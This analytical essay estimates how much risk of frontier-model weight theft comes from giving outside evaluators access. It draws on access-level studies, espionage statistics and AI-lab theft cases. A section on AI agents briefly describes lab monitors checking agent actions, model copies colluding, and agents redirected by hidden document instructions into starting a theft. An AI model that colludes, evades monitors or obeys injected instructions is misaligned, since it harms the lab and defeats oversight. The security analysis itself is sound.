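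Reaching SL5 also involves serious technical problems. Current AI chips lack some of the protections the SL5 draft calls for, and chipmakers need years to add new ones. The commercial threat models for these chips exclude physical attacks. It is also uncertain whether encryption can adequately protect long-distance links between a lab's sites against a state attacker. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written by one of the researchers behind RAND's 2024 study and published by the American think tank IFP, proposes a national programme to reach SL5, with personnel security among its main tasks. The scale of the proposal implies that labs are unlikely to reach SL5 alone.

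If a lab aims for SL5 but only gets its technical risk down to 40 per cent, giving access to 20 more people, each carrying a 0.1 per cent risk, raises its total risk from about 43 to 44 per cent. Keeping them out would still prevent some thefts, but the lab would gain much more by reducing its technical risk.

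## Does the risk come from the number of people or from the access they are given?

Most of the examples so far gave every added person the same chance of opening a route to the weights, usually 0.1 per cent. This simplifies the arithmetic but treats a researcher who types questions into a web page the same as one who has the whole model on a hard drive. The per-person risk *q* could differ between the two by a factor of a thousand or more.

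### What still has to fail

If a researcher doesn't have a copy of the weights, a thief using the researcher's account has to get past the controls between the account and the weights, then move terabytes of data out of the lab before anyone stops the transfer. The thief could be the researcher or an attacker who has taken over the account.

| Kind of access | What the person can do | What would still have to fail |
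|---|---|---|
| Querying | Send text and read the output | The interface, the protections on the servers that run the model, and the limits on outgoing data |
| Fine-tuning | Supply training data that changes a version of the model kept at the lab | The checks on what the training service accepts, the protections on its servers, and the limits on outgoing data |
| Studying internals | Read the model's intermediate computations, sometimes by running their own code | The barrier between research code and the weights, and the limits on outgoing data |
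| Holding a copy | Run the model on their own machines | Nothing at the lab, only the holder's own honesty and security |

An example with invented numbers shows how much these steps matter. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in a year that somebody tries to steal the weights through a given researcher. If the researcher can only send queries, the thief has a 2 per cent chance of breaking out of the interface, a 10 per cent chance of getting from there to the weights, and a 20 per cent chance of getting them out unnoticed. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a *q* of 0.0004 per cent.

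A fine-tuning service accepts more complicated input, so its users are more likely to break out of it. If that chance is 10 per cent, *q* rises to 0.002 per cent. Research code that runs close to the weights has fewer barriers to cross. If it has a 30 per cent chance of reading the file, *q* is 0.06 per cent. For someone with a copy of the weights, *q* could be the full 1 per cent. On these figures, one person with a copy poses as much risk as 2,500 people who can only send queries.

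### Automated limits and human review

Those 2,500 people may pose even less risk than the multiplication suggests, because they all use the same interface. Buck Shlegeris, who studies how to use AI systems safely even when they can't be trusted, explains in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* that companies restrain outsiders mainly with automated limits that should hold whatever the user does. For example, nothing a Facebook user types into a new post should reveal a stranger's private messages. Facebook has far too many users for its staff to check each one, so it relies on code.

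Engineers need broader permissions than users and couldn't do their jobs under any fixed set of limits, so companies rely on other people to check them. A colleague reviews new code before it can touch sensitive data, and several people have to approve a sensitive command. These checks take human labour, but there are fewer engineers than users. An engineer caught testing the defences can also lose their job or go to prison, while an anonymous user can often try again.

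If the automated limits hold, the number of people they restrain hardly matters. In the example above, there is a 0.04 per cent chance that all three barriers around query access fail. Suppose the system either has a usable flaw that anyone who tries will find, or has no such flaw. With 10,000 researchers, somebody will almost certainly try, so the risk is 0.04 per cent. Treating each researcher as a separate chance would give about 4 per cent, which is a hundred times too high.

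Attackers don't find every flaw at the first attempt, so more users mean more chances of finding one. But if the lab already offers the same interface to millions of customers, another 20 researchers hardly increase the number of attempts. They add more if they use a separate system, built for unreleased models, that no customer has used.

An outside researcher can be either an outsider or an insider in Shlegeris's sense, depending on their access. A university researcher who sends queries is an outsider, like a customer. An embedded evaluator with employee-like access is closer to an insider. Labs have to check people with that access largely by hand, so their number matters more than the number of outsiders.

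Suppose 50 insiders each make two sensitive requests a week, and the lab has just enough reviewers to check those 100 requests carefully. Adding 20 insiders raises the total to 140 requests. Unless the lab adds reviewers, each request gets 29 per cent less attention, including those from the original 50 insiders. The newcomers then raise everyone's *q*, an effect the basic formula leaves out.

The distinction between insiders and outsiders is less clear in real attacks. One reader of Shlegeris's post pointed out that the most damaging outsiders are those who steal an insider's login. Shlegeris describes a spectrum, since security staff also investigate odd behaviour by outsiders, and companies build restricted tools so that engineers seldom need their full access. A lab can also build restricted tools for evaluators. If evaluators can do nine tenths of their work with these tools, human reviewers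 only have to check the rest.

### How two studies rate each kind of access

The most detailed attempt to match kinds of access to security risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. It drew on three online workshops and separate consultations, which together involved 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff from frontier labs. Google, which has its own frontier models to protect, supported the project.

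The study covers seven categories of risk:

- model theft, in which the authors include distillation as well as copying the weights;
- capability reconstruction, or learning enough about how a lab built its model to build a similar one;
- model manipulation, such as planting hidden behaviour;
- jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safety training;
- accidental exposure;
- credential compromise, such as a stolen login;
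- access persistence, meaning access that stays open after it should have ended.

The authors' Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A "high" rating means that the access is a main way to carry out the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" access helps noticeably, and "low" access helps only indirectly. These are the ratings for the two risks closest to the subject here:

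| Kind of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Querying | Medium | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not applicable |
| Training data | Not applicable | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low |

Hurel and colleagues base the medium rating for querying on distillation and similar copying through the interface, which gives the thief an imitation of the model but not the original weights. The rating is therefore not evidence that query access endangers the weights themselves. The high rating for reading internals does concern the weights, since it includes copying them directly.

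A high rating means that an attacker would benefit a lot from this access, but the chance of theft could still be very low at a lab with good controls. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and want to test them against real incidents. Their tables are also inconsistent in places. In the matrix, they rate the theft risk from the ability to change internals as medium, but in another table they leave theft off the list of risks for that access.

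Hurel and colleagues borrow their scale for depth of access from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. That paper reviews existing research and company practice, and proposes three levels:

- **AL1:** evaluators send queries and receive basic information about the model. They may also get versions without the usual safeguards.
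- **AL2:** evaluators can also fine-tune the model and see the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens.
- **AL3:** evaluators can also see and change the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer) and get much fuller information about how the lab built it.

Charnock and colleagues think security guarantees remain strong under query access. At AL2, token probabilities could reveal details of the architecture, such as the width of the model's layers. AL3 carries the greatest risk, because activations and related data can help somebody reverse-engineer the model and perhaps recover some of its weights. The lab can reduce that risk by having evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on its servers.

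The paper concludes that AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that labs could offer it now. This judgement is reasonable, but nobody tested it by attacking a lab's systems. There is even less evidence on AL3. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had used such deep access only on models whose weights were already public, so theft was not a risk. Goodfire's planned work on the internals of OpenAI's models could provide some of the first experience with such access to a closed model.

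The two studies are hard to reconcile on one point, because the RUSI matrix gives a single high rating for reading internals at both AL2 and AL3. It therefore rates a researcher who sees selected activations through an interface the same as one who can read the full weights. For a lab deciding how many people to admit, that difference in access matters far more than whether it admits 10 people or 20.

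Charnock and colleagues also treat time as a separate part of access. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, though some evaluators have had a week or less. Counting only the number of people leaves out how long each one has access. If the risk per person per week is constant, 60 evaluators with four weeks of access each create less risk (240 person-weeks) than six with access all year (312 person-weeks), provided the lab closes the accounts on time. If it forgets, all 60 accounts remain possible routes to theft for the rest of the year. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically for this reason.

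### Ten people at one institute or at ten

If a lab gives ten outside researchers its own laptops, accounts and desks, they use the existing routes into its systems, much as ten new employees would, and an attacker gains no new route. METR's team at Anthropic, which has company hardware and office space, is close to this arrangement. If the researchers connect from their own institute instead, an attacker could also try to get in through the institute's network, IT department or suppliers.

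The number of institutes matters much less if everyone uses the lab's equipment. If researchers use only the lab's computers, the earlier figure of 1 per cent for an institute's shared systems might fall to, say, 0.05 per cent, while the figure for each researcher stays at 0.1 per cent. The institute's figure wouldn't fall to zero, because an attacker who controls its email could still send a researcher a convincing message.

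| Arrangement | Chance that at least one new route opens |
|---|---|
| Ten people at one institute, on its computers | 2.0% |
| Ten people at ten institutes, on the institutes' computers | 10.5% |
| Ten people from ten institutes, on the lab's computers | 1.5% |

Multiplying these figures by 1 − *b* gives the marginal risk. The figures are invented, but in this example moving everyone onto the lab's computers lowers the risk more than cutting the number of institutes from ten to one.

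Hurel and colleagues describe an August 2025 attack that went through a supplier. Attackers stole login tokens belonging to Drift, a Salesloft chatbot that many businesses had connected to their customer records. They used the tokens to get into those businesses' data, where they looked for more passwords and keys. A business could have lost its records this way even if it had strictly limited which employees could see them. An evaluator's suppliers could expose a lab in the same way if they store the lab's credentials on their systems.

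If an institute holds a copy of the weights, people the lab never approved may be able to read the file, including the institute's system administrators and staff at the company that hosts its servers. A lab that has approved ten researchers might be trusting 15 or 20 people. Copies can also spread further than the lab intended. Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

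These are good reasons to check organisations as well as individuals. The RUSI study recommends assessing an evaluator's security before granting access. One assessment covers everyone at an organisation, so vetting ten researchers at one institute takes less effort than vetting ten researchers at ten different institutes. That favours starting with a few organisations.

However, concentrating researchers in one place can weaken some safeguards, such as requiring two people to approve a transfer, which assume that an attacker can't easily control both. If both approvers log in through the same institute's account system, one break-in may be enough. A lab that uses outsiders as approvers should pair each of them with someone from a different organisation.

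### Research secrets spread with people

The number of people matters more when the lab is protecting ideas, which are found in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. RAND calls these ideas algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts RAND's earlier work on weights, with help from 20 experts.

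Some of the most valuable insights are small. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models rely, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Anyone who knows such an idea can reveal it without a second person's approval and without getting past any other barrier.

RAND lists 44 ways to steal insights, most of them carried over from its study of weights. The new ones include drawing people out in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and approaching former employees. People who leave a lab still remember what they learned, so the number of people an insight could be stolen from includes those whose access ended months ago, at least until the insight goes out of date or someone else discovers it.

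RAND concludes that the more people work with an insight, the more likely it is to leak. Its main remedy is to divide the information so that fewer people know each part. Suppose a lab has five secrets and 20 researchers, each with a 1 per cent chance of leaking everything they know. If all 20 know all five secrets, each secret has an 18 per cent chance of leaking, and the lab loses 0.9 secrets on average. If each researcher knows only one secret, and four people know each, the chance per secret falls to 4 per cent and the average loss to 0.2, although the chance that somebody leaks something is still 18 per cent.

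So even for secrets, the total number of people is a crude measure of risk. The risk depends more on how many people know each secret, and an outside researcher may know very few secrets. Charnock and colleagues separate access to a model from information about it, and suggest that a lab worried about its secrets could offer deeper access to the model instead of more information. The RUSI ratings also support this separation. Training data gets a high rating for capability reconstruction but isn't rated for theft, while querying gets a low rating for reconstruction.

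On-site evaluators are harder to classify. Anthropic doesn't show METR's team the architecture, but people who share an office with researchers for months will pick things up. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several labs could unintentionally carry such knowledge between them. METR is an assessor at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Using a separate team for each lab would reduce this risk, but more people would then know each lab's secrets.

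A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they provide only one model. A leaked insight into a lab's methods could improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A lab may therefore have good reason to limit how many people learn its methods, even if it lets many more query the model. This is a reason to protect the methods, though people sometimes present it as an argument about the weights.

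### AI agents have access too

Counting only people leaves out AI agents, a large and growing group that also has access. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, for example by writing and running code. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that an automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out.

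Shlegeris thinks agents combine the hardest parts of guarding against insiders and outsiders. They need an engineer's broad permissions to do an engineer's work, but there are far too many of them for people to check. At the time he wrote, security staff at AI companies often told him they planned to treat agents as outsiders and give them only small, carefully restricted interfaces. He doubted this would work, but wasn't sure. Several readers disagreed. One, with a background in IT administration, thought a lab could separate the machines that run a model from the tools the model is allowed to use, and investigate anything that crosses the boundary.

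Anthropic's figures show that people can do little of the checking themselves. In August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. Each week, a separate system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work for further automated review, and about 50 cases reach a human. Agents may have an insider's permissions, but automated limits provide nearly all the restraint on them. The figures don't include the number of harmful actions the monitor missed.

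Adding 20 people at a lab with 30,000 agents could still matter, even though it increases the total by less than 0.1 per cent. That total may include many agents that can't reach the weights, and agents that run on the same model aren't separate risks in the way people are. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-million chance per year of opening a route to the weights. The total risk is about 3 per cent if the agents fail independently, but still one in a million if they all fail together or not at all.

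People and agents also pose different risks. A foreign intelligence service can bribe a researcher or threaten their family, and the researcher can pass on ideas from memory. By contrast, an attacker may be able to redirect an agent with instructions hidden in a document. One of Shlegeris's readers observed that copies of the same model could agree on a plan to rob a company much more easily than an accountant and an electrician could.

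The agents also don't create enough baseline risk to support the saturation argument in this example. Even if they add the full 3 per cent, 20 people at 0.1 per cent each still raise the total by 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.0 without the agents. But the agents do weaken an objection based on head count alone. A lab that runs thousands of them with internal permissions already accepts that it can manage a very large number of access holders by restricting and monitoring what they do. If it turns away 20 researchers, it needs a reason based on their access or trustworthiness.

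Researchers will also want to use their own agents. A researcher who directs 50 agents adds 51 access holders, even if only the researcher is on the visitor list. If the researcher's account can only send queries, the agents can only send queries too. If the account can read the weights, an agent that opens a document containing malicious instructions might start a theft that the researcher never intended.

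## What do past spies and leaks show about the risk per person?

The 0.1 per cent in most of the examples so far was an illustration. No AI lab has published a measured rate, so an estimate of *q* has to come largely from people trusted with other secrets, such as American officials with security clearances and the staff who built the first atomic bomb. Their records show how often people betray a secret, but *q* also depends on whether a disloyal employee can get the weights out and how often an honest one lets a thief in by accident.

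### Spies among Americans with security clearances

The US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, keeps a database of Americans who spied or tried to. Herbig (2017) used it in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* to study 209 people who committed espionage or closely related offences. Of these, 138 held a security clearance when they began, 62 held none, and the status of the other nine is unknown.

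Calculating a rate also requires the number of people with clearances. The Director of National Intelligence counted about 4.2 million in October 2015. Earlier totals are patchy, so this calculation uses an assumed average of 3.5 million since 1947.

1. Over the 69 years from 1947 to 2015, 3.5 million people make about 242 million person-years.
2. Dividing 138 spies by 242 million person-years gives 0.57 per million person-years.

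The rate would be 0.80 known spies per million clearance holders per year if the number of holders averaged 2.5 million, and 0.44 if it averaged 4.5 million. At the middle rate of about 0.57, a group of 20 has about one chance in 88,000 each year of producing a known spy.

People with more valuable access spied more often. Of the 138, 95 had Top Secret clearance or higher. If a third of all clearance holders were at that level, which was roughly true in 2015, their rate was about 1.2 per million person-years, more than four times the rate for everyone below that level. This may be because foreign services pursued them harder or because American investigators watched them more closely.

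The database also includes people who never reached a foreign government. Robert Hoffman, a retired submariner, left naval secrets for the FBI, which was posing as a Russian. Of the 67 people who began spying after 1990, the authorities stopped about a quarter before they could pass anything on.

These rates count spies only in the year they start, but a spy may continue for decades. Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst, reported to Cuba for 17 years. If spies remain active for five years on average, the chance that a randomly chosen clearance holder is *already* a spy is about 3 in a million. A lab faces that risk from the first day it gives someone access. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez at graduate school in 1983, six years before she began working for a series of American agencies, and she later recruited Montes.

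### Four spies at Los Alamos

The rate was far higher at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* names four Soviet sources who worked there: Klaus Fuchs, Ted Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. The laboratory had roughly 2,500 staff at its wartime peak, and about 6,000 people lived on the site.

Four spies among the 2,500 staff at Los Alamos is 0.16 per cent. If the laboratory had been fully staffed for two and a half years, the rate would be 640 spies per million person-years (four in 6,250). Counting all 6,000 residents lowers the rate to about 270. These rates are roughly 470 to 1,100 times the rate for clearance holders. With only four cases, chance alone could make the Los Alamos rates wrong by a factor of about three in either direction.

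A state has good reason to put more couriers, money and time into a priority target like this, where it has fewer people to study than in a government of millions. An important secret also attracts volunteers. At 19, Hall approached a Soviet representative in New York because he thought the Soviet Union shouldn't face an enemy with a monopoly on the bomb. Fuchs had offered information while still working in England.

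Weaknesses in the Manhattan Project's security made spying easier. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how two mutually hostile agencies, the FBI and army intelligence, shared the job of finding spies. The project also couldn't be selective about which scientists it hired during the war, and many of the best were sympathetic to the Soviet Union.

No country today has that kind of following among AI researchers. Los Alamos is also famous partly because its security failed, so its rate is probably higher than at a typical priority target. The Soviet Union also benefited from having more than one source, because getting the same bomb design from two spies reassured Soviet scientists that the FBI hadn't planted it. Someone who steals a model's weights can check them by running the model, so a second thief adds little.

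Other differences make a lab more exposed. Private companies have nothing like the government's clearance system. According to the essay, money is also likely to matter more as a motive in business, where the penalties for spying are lower. The essay also suggests that belief in open-source software could motivate a leak. Someone with that belief might publish the weights without talking to a foreign government.

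### Spies nobody caught

Courts convicted only two of the four known Los Alamos spies, Fuchs and Greenglass. American intelligence identified Hall from decrypted Soviet cables, but the government didn't prosecute him because it didn't want to reveal that it could read the cables. The public learned about him in 1995 and about Seborer, the fourth spy, only in 2019. A count of convictions would have missed half of the known spies, even though the United States was reading some of the messages about them.

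Herbig is certain that her total is incomplete. If half of all spies with clearances ever become known, the true rate of spying among people with clearances is about 1.1 per million person-years. If only one in ten does, the rate is 5.7, still 47 to 112 times lower than at Los Alamos. Undetected spies could therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

The record for AI labs is even thinner. A company that quietly dismisses an employee it suspects may leave no public trace. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked better sharing of security incidents as the field's second most important priority. Pooled records would also help researchers estimate *q*, especially if labs reported how many people had each kind of access.

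### Grimes's model of exposed secrets

The physicist David Robert Grimes asked in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) how long a large conspiracy could last before someone inside it told the public.

Suppose *N* people know a secret, and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Grimes treated exposures as random events that happen at an average rate of φ a year. The chance *L* that the secret has come out after *t* years is then

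*L* = 1 − e^(−φ*t*).

To estimate *p*, Grimes used three secrets that were exposed. The largest was PRISM, the surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes counted 30,000 people involved and about six years before exposure. If the chance of exposure had reached 50 per cent by then, φ is 0.116 a year and *p* is about 4.1 in a million. The Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left black men's syphilis untreated, gives 4.2 in a million. A scandal over FBI forensic evidence gives 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest figure, which makes a conspiracy most likely to stay secret.

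With that figure, a secret known to 1,000 people has about a 4 per cent chance of coming out within ten years. With the FBI figure, the chance is about 89 per cent.

Critics soon found a mistake in how Grimes handled groups that shrink as their members die. He put the group's current size into the formula, so in his curves the chance that a secret had *ever* come out fell over time, which is impossible. The journal, *PLOS ONE*, published a correction later in 2016. For a shrinking group, the calculation has to add up the risk from each year. The mistake doesn't affect a group of constant size.

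The formula also caps φ at 1, so the model allows at most one exposure a year on average, even if a million people know. This cap hardly matters for a group the size of a lab, where φ is close to *N* times *p*.

The data are a bigger problem. All three secrets came out, and leaving out secrets that were kept would tend to make *p* too high. But the 30,000 figure for PRISM was roughly the agency's whole workforce, and far fewer people may have known about the program. If only 1,000 did, *p* is about 120 in a million, 30 times higher.

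Grimes's lowest rate is about seven times the rate for known spies with clearances. The two estimates aren't really independent, since Herbig counts leaks to the press as a type of espionage and includes Snowden. Unlike spies, Grimes's leakers want the public to know, so his *p* is more useful for estimating the risk that someone publishes a model than the risk that someone secretly gives it to a state.

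### What people have taken from AI companies

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing confidential AI technology on behalf of China (The Indian Express mentions the case without naming him). The original indictment charged him with four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors accused him of taking more than 500 files, which described the building blocks of the data centres where Google trains and runs large models, according to Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets*. Ding was an employee, and the charges did not allege that he took weights.

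Google was slow to learn what he was doing. Prosecutors said that within weeks of the first theft, a Chinese technology company offered to make him its chief technology officer, and that he also founded his own company. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reports that Google discovered three days after he resigned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing.

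The case against the OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 is unproven. The National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room he had no permission to enter. He has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications. A judge granted him bail in November, saying there was "no spy story", and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

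At that hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. But a week earlier, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A court filing says he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reports that OpenAI had no indication of improper access to weights, source code or customer data. He was an employee at the time, but it would be wrong to count him as a spy when estimating *q*.

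The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta began sending copies to researchers outside the company in February 2023. The public still doesn't know who posted them online, and no criminal case followed. The leaker was probably an outsider with approved access, but may have been an employee or someone who took a researcher's copy.

If 1,000 people had received LLaMA by then, which is a guess, one leak in the first week is a rate of 0.1 per cent per person per week, or about 5 per cent over a year. The researchers had little reason to keep the model secret, since Meta was sending it to a large and lightly vetted group. An evaluator who has to pass a background check and could be prosecuted for leaking the model would presumably be far more careful.

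### Careless people, volunteers and recruits

Staff at the electronics company Samsung reportedly gave sensitive company data to ChatGPT at least three times. One employee pasted in source code to get help with it, and another submitted the contents of a whole meeting to get minutes. Mistakes like these need no attacker, so they become more common as more people have access. But they reveal little about the risk of losing weights, because terabytes of data are too large to paste into a chatbot by accident. A careless researcher is more likely to lose a login, and a thief would still have to find a way from that login to the weights.

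A recruited leaker can choose what to take and keep taking it. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had looked up private information about the kingdom's critics. According to Townhall's *A Former Twitter Employee Has Been Convicted of Spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022), a Saudi official gave him a watch worth $42,000 and two payments of $100,000. That is far less than the $100 million or more that Banerjee thought a set of weights might sell for, so the price will seldom deter a state that finds a willing employee.

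Herbig found that 60 per cent of spies who began after 1990 volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited about a quarter, and family or friends recruited the rest. The model of a service with time for only three approaches therefore suits that quarter. Volunteers add risk in proportion to the number of people with access, as the basic formula assumes.

The true share of recruits is probably higher, because the most common way to volunteer was to contact a foreign embassy, which makes a spy easier to catch. In the 1980s, for example, the FBI noticed Randy Jeffries, a messenger with stolen papers, when he visited the Soviet Military Office in Washington. A recruit with a trained handler can avoid such visits.

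### Are outsiders riskier than employees?

Government contractors are the closest comparison to embedded evaluators in Herbig's data, because both work for one organisation but have access to another's secrets. Contractors made up 11 or 12 per cent of spies in the two earlier periods and 21 per cent after 1990. Herbig thinks the increase probably reflects the large number of contractors hired after the attacks of September 2001.

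Of the 45 known spies after 1990 who were contractors, civil servants or military personnel, 14 were contractors. If contractors held between a fifth and a quarter of clearances, a contractor was about 1.4 to 1.8 times as likely as a government employee to become a known spy. With so few cases, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.4, so it isn't clear that contractors are riskier, though a threefold difference is possible.

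The 62 spies without clearances are weaker evidence of a risk from outsiders than they might seem. Of these, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access, so a trusted insider made the theft possible. Another 16 passed only unclassified information, and ten relied on memories of secrets they had once been allowed to see, which wouldn't work for a file of weights. Only five stole classified material.

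Jeffries was one of those five, and his case shows that an outsider's coworkers can also be a risk. His employer transcribed secret testimony for Congress and had lied to government auditors about its security. He had no clearance and had worked there for two months when he took papers he was supposed to destroy. The equivalent at a research institute might be a technician the AI lab has never heard of, which is another reason to have outside researchers work only on the lab's own equipment.

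Keeping people out because of where they were born can also backfire. During the Cold War the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations that he was a spy. He went on to build missile systems for China.

None of these data are about AI evaluators, and they offer little support for assuming that a vetted evaluator is five times as risky as an employee. A factor of five is more plausible for people whom the lab hasn't vetted and who work on their own institute's computers.

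### A range for *q*

The historical rates differ by a factor of about a thousand:

| Basis | Cases per million people per year | Chance of at least one case among 20 people in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Known spies with clearances | 0.6 | 0.001% |
| Grimes's lowest rate | 4 | 0.008% |
| Spies with clearances, if one in ten becomes known | 6 | 0.01% |
| Los Alamos, all residents | 270 | 0.5% |
| Los Alamos, laboratory staff | 640 | 1.3% |

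The first three rates are too low for someone with access to the weights of an unreleased frontier model. Most clearance holders never see anything that a foreign state would make a top priority, and the government has vetted them more thoroughly than a private lab can. A reasonable lower limit is 10 in a million (0.001 per cent) per person per year.

An upper limit can start from the rate for laboratory staff at Los Alamos, doubled to allow for undetected spies, which is about 1,300 in a million a year. Copying weights past a lab's controls is harder than describing a bomb design, so perhaps half of those people would succeed, which lowers the figure to about 640. Stolen logins and honest mistakes might add another 50 per cent, for a total of nearly 1,000 in a million, or 0.1 per cent a year. Both the halving and the 50 per cent increase are guesses.

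A defensible range for *q* is therefore 0.001 to 0.1 per cent a year for a vetted person with supervised access to the weights, at a lab that a leading state has made a priority target. The earlier examples used 0.1 per cent, the top of that range. A fair middle estimate is 0.01 per cent, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Twenty such people would add at most 0.02 to 2 percentage points a year to the risk of theft.

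The range doesn't cover researchers who keep a copy on their own institute's machines. Given the LLaMA leak, it is reasonable to assume a risk of 1 per cent or more per person per year for a large, lightly vetted group of them. For someone who can only send queries, even 0.001 per cent may be too high, because a thief would also have to break through the interface. Tests in which hired attackers try to do this could show how often it would work, but the history of spying can't.

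## How does the added risk vary with the lab's security and the attacker's ability?

The historical range for *q* applies to vetted people at a lab that a leading state has made a priority target. The odds differ for other labs and attackers. A lab that improves its security usually lowers both *b* and *q*, though seldom by the same proportion. Most of the examples so far held one of them fixed, which can mislead readers about which labs should worry most about new access holders.

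### A top state against three labs

Suppose a leading state tries hard to steal the weights from three labs in the same year, and each lab has just given 20 more people access. The inputs are illustrative. The first two labs supervise their outsiders loosely, so their *q* is five times the top of the historical range.

| Lab | *b* | *q* | Chance of theft with 20 more people | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
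|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 0.5% | 91.0% | 1.0 | 1% |
| Middling | 50% | 0.5% | 54.8% | 4.8 | 10% |
| Strong | 5% | 0.05% | 5.9% | 0.9 | 19% |

The rise in percentage points is largest at the middling lab. The rise equals the chance that at least one newcomer opens a route, multiplied by the chance that the existing routes would have failed. At both the weak and the middling lab, the 20 newcomers have a 9.5 per cent chance of opening a route. The existing routes fail 10 per cent of the time at the weak lab and 50 per cent at the middling one, so the rise is five times as large at the middling lab. At the strong lab, the existing routes fail 95 per cent of the time, but the chance that a newcomer opens a route is only 1 per cent, so the rise is a fifth of that at the middling lab.

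Once *b* is 50 per cent or lower, 1 − *b* can no longer double, so any further security improvement that halves *q* must lower the rise. If better security cuts *b* and *q* in the same proportion, the rise is roughly proportional to *b*(1 − *b*), which is largest when *b* is 50 per cent.

The relative rise keeps growing because it is the absolute rise divided by *b*. The ratio (1 − *b*)/*b* is about 0.1 at the weak lab, 1 at the middling lab and 19 at the strong one. Between the middling and the strong lab, the ratio grows 19-fold while the newcomers become about ten times less dangerous, so the relative rise roughly doubles. But if the strong lab got *q* below about 0.025 per cent, its relative rise would be smaller than the middling lab's.

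A serious year-long operation against a leading lab probably has a 50 to 95 per cent chance of success, which would put most of today's labs between the weak and middling rows. A lab that moved from the weak row to the middling one would cut its total risk by 40 per cent, but giving the same 20 people access would then add five times as many percentage points of risk as before. Its security team could then reasonably object to a request for access that it had approved a year earlier.

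One lab can also be in two rows at once. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential" security, in which a lab adds extra defences, strong enough to stop at least OC4 attackers, around any internal model that poses more risk than its leading public one. Researchers who need only the less protected models would then not raise the risk of theft for the better protected ones, as long as the lab kept the two sets of systems apart.

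### A criminal group against the same labs

A well-funded criminal group has less chance than a state at every lab. These inputs are illustrative too.

| Lab | *b* | *q* | Chance of theft with 20 more people | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 0.2% | 32.7% | 2.7 | 9% |
| Middling | 5% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 3.7 | 75% |
| Strong | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.2 | 200% |

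At the middling lab, the group's *b* is a tenth of the state's, but its *q* is two fifths of the state's. A gang can bribe, threaten or trick people nearly as well as a state can, but it has fewer other ways to get in. The feasibility scores in RAND's 2024 study give some support for this pattern. Bribery and extortion each score 4 out of 5 for OC3, the class that includes crime syndicates, 4 for OC4, and 5 for the top-priority state operations in OC5. Tricking people into giving up their logins scores 5 for all three classes, while having a ready supply of zero-days scores 2, 4 and 5.

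Getting a candidate hired at the target is an exception, with scores of 1, 3 and 5, so a patient infiltrator probably works for a state. The bribery score may also overstate a typical gang's ability, because RAND scored the most capable attacker in each class and OC3 includes both gangs and disgruntled employees.

At the weak lab, the newcomers add 2.7 percentage points to the criminals' chance of success and only 1.0 to the state's. If a theft by either counts equally, criminals account for almost three quarters of the rise in the expected number of thefts. Their share is 44 per cent at the middling lab and 17 per cent at the strong one. The saturation argument is most persuasive at a weak lab, but applying it only to the state leaves out most of the added risk there.

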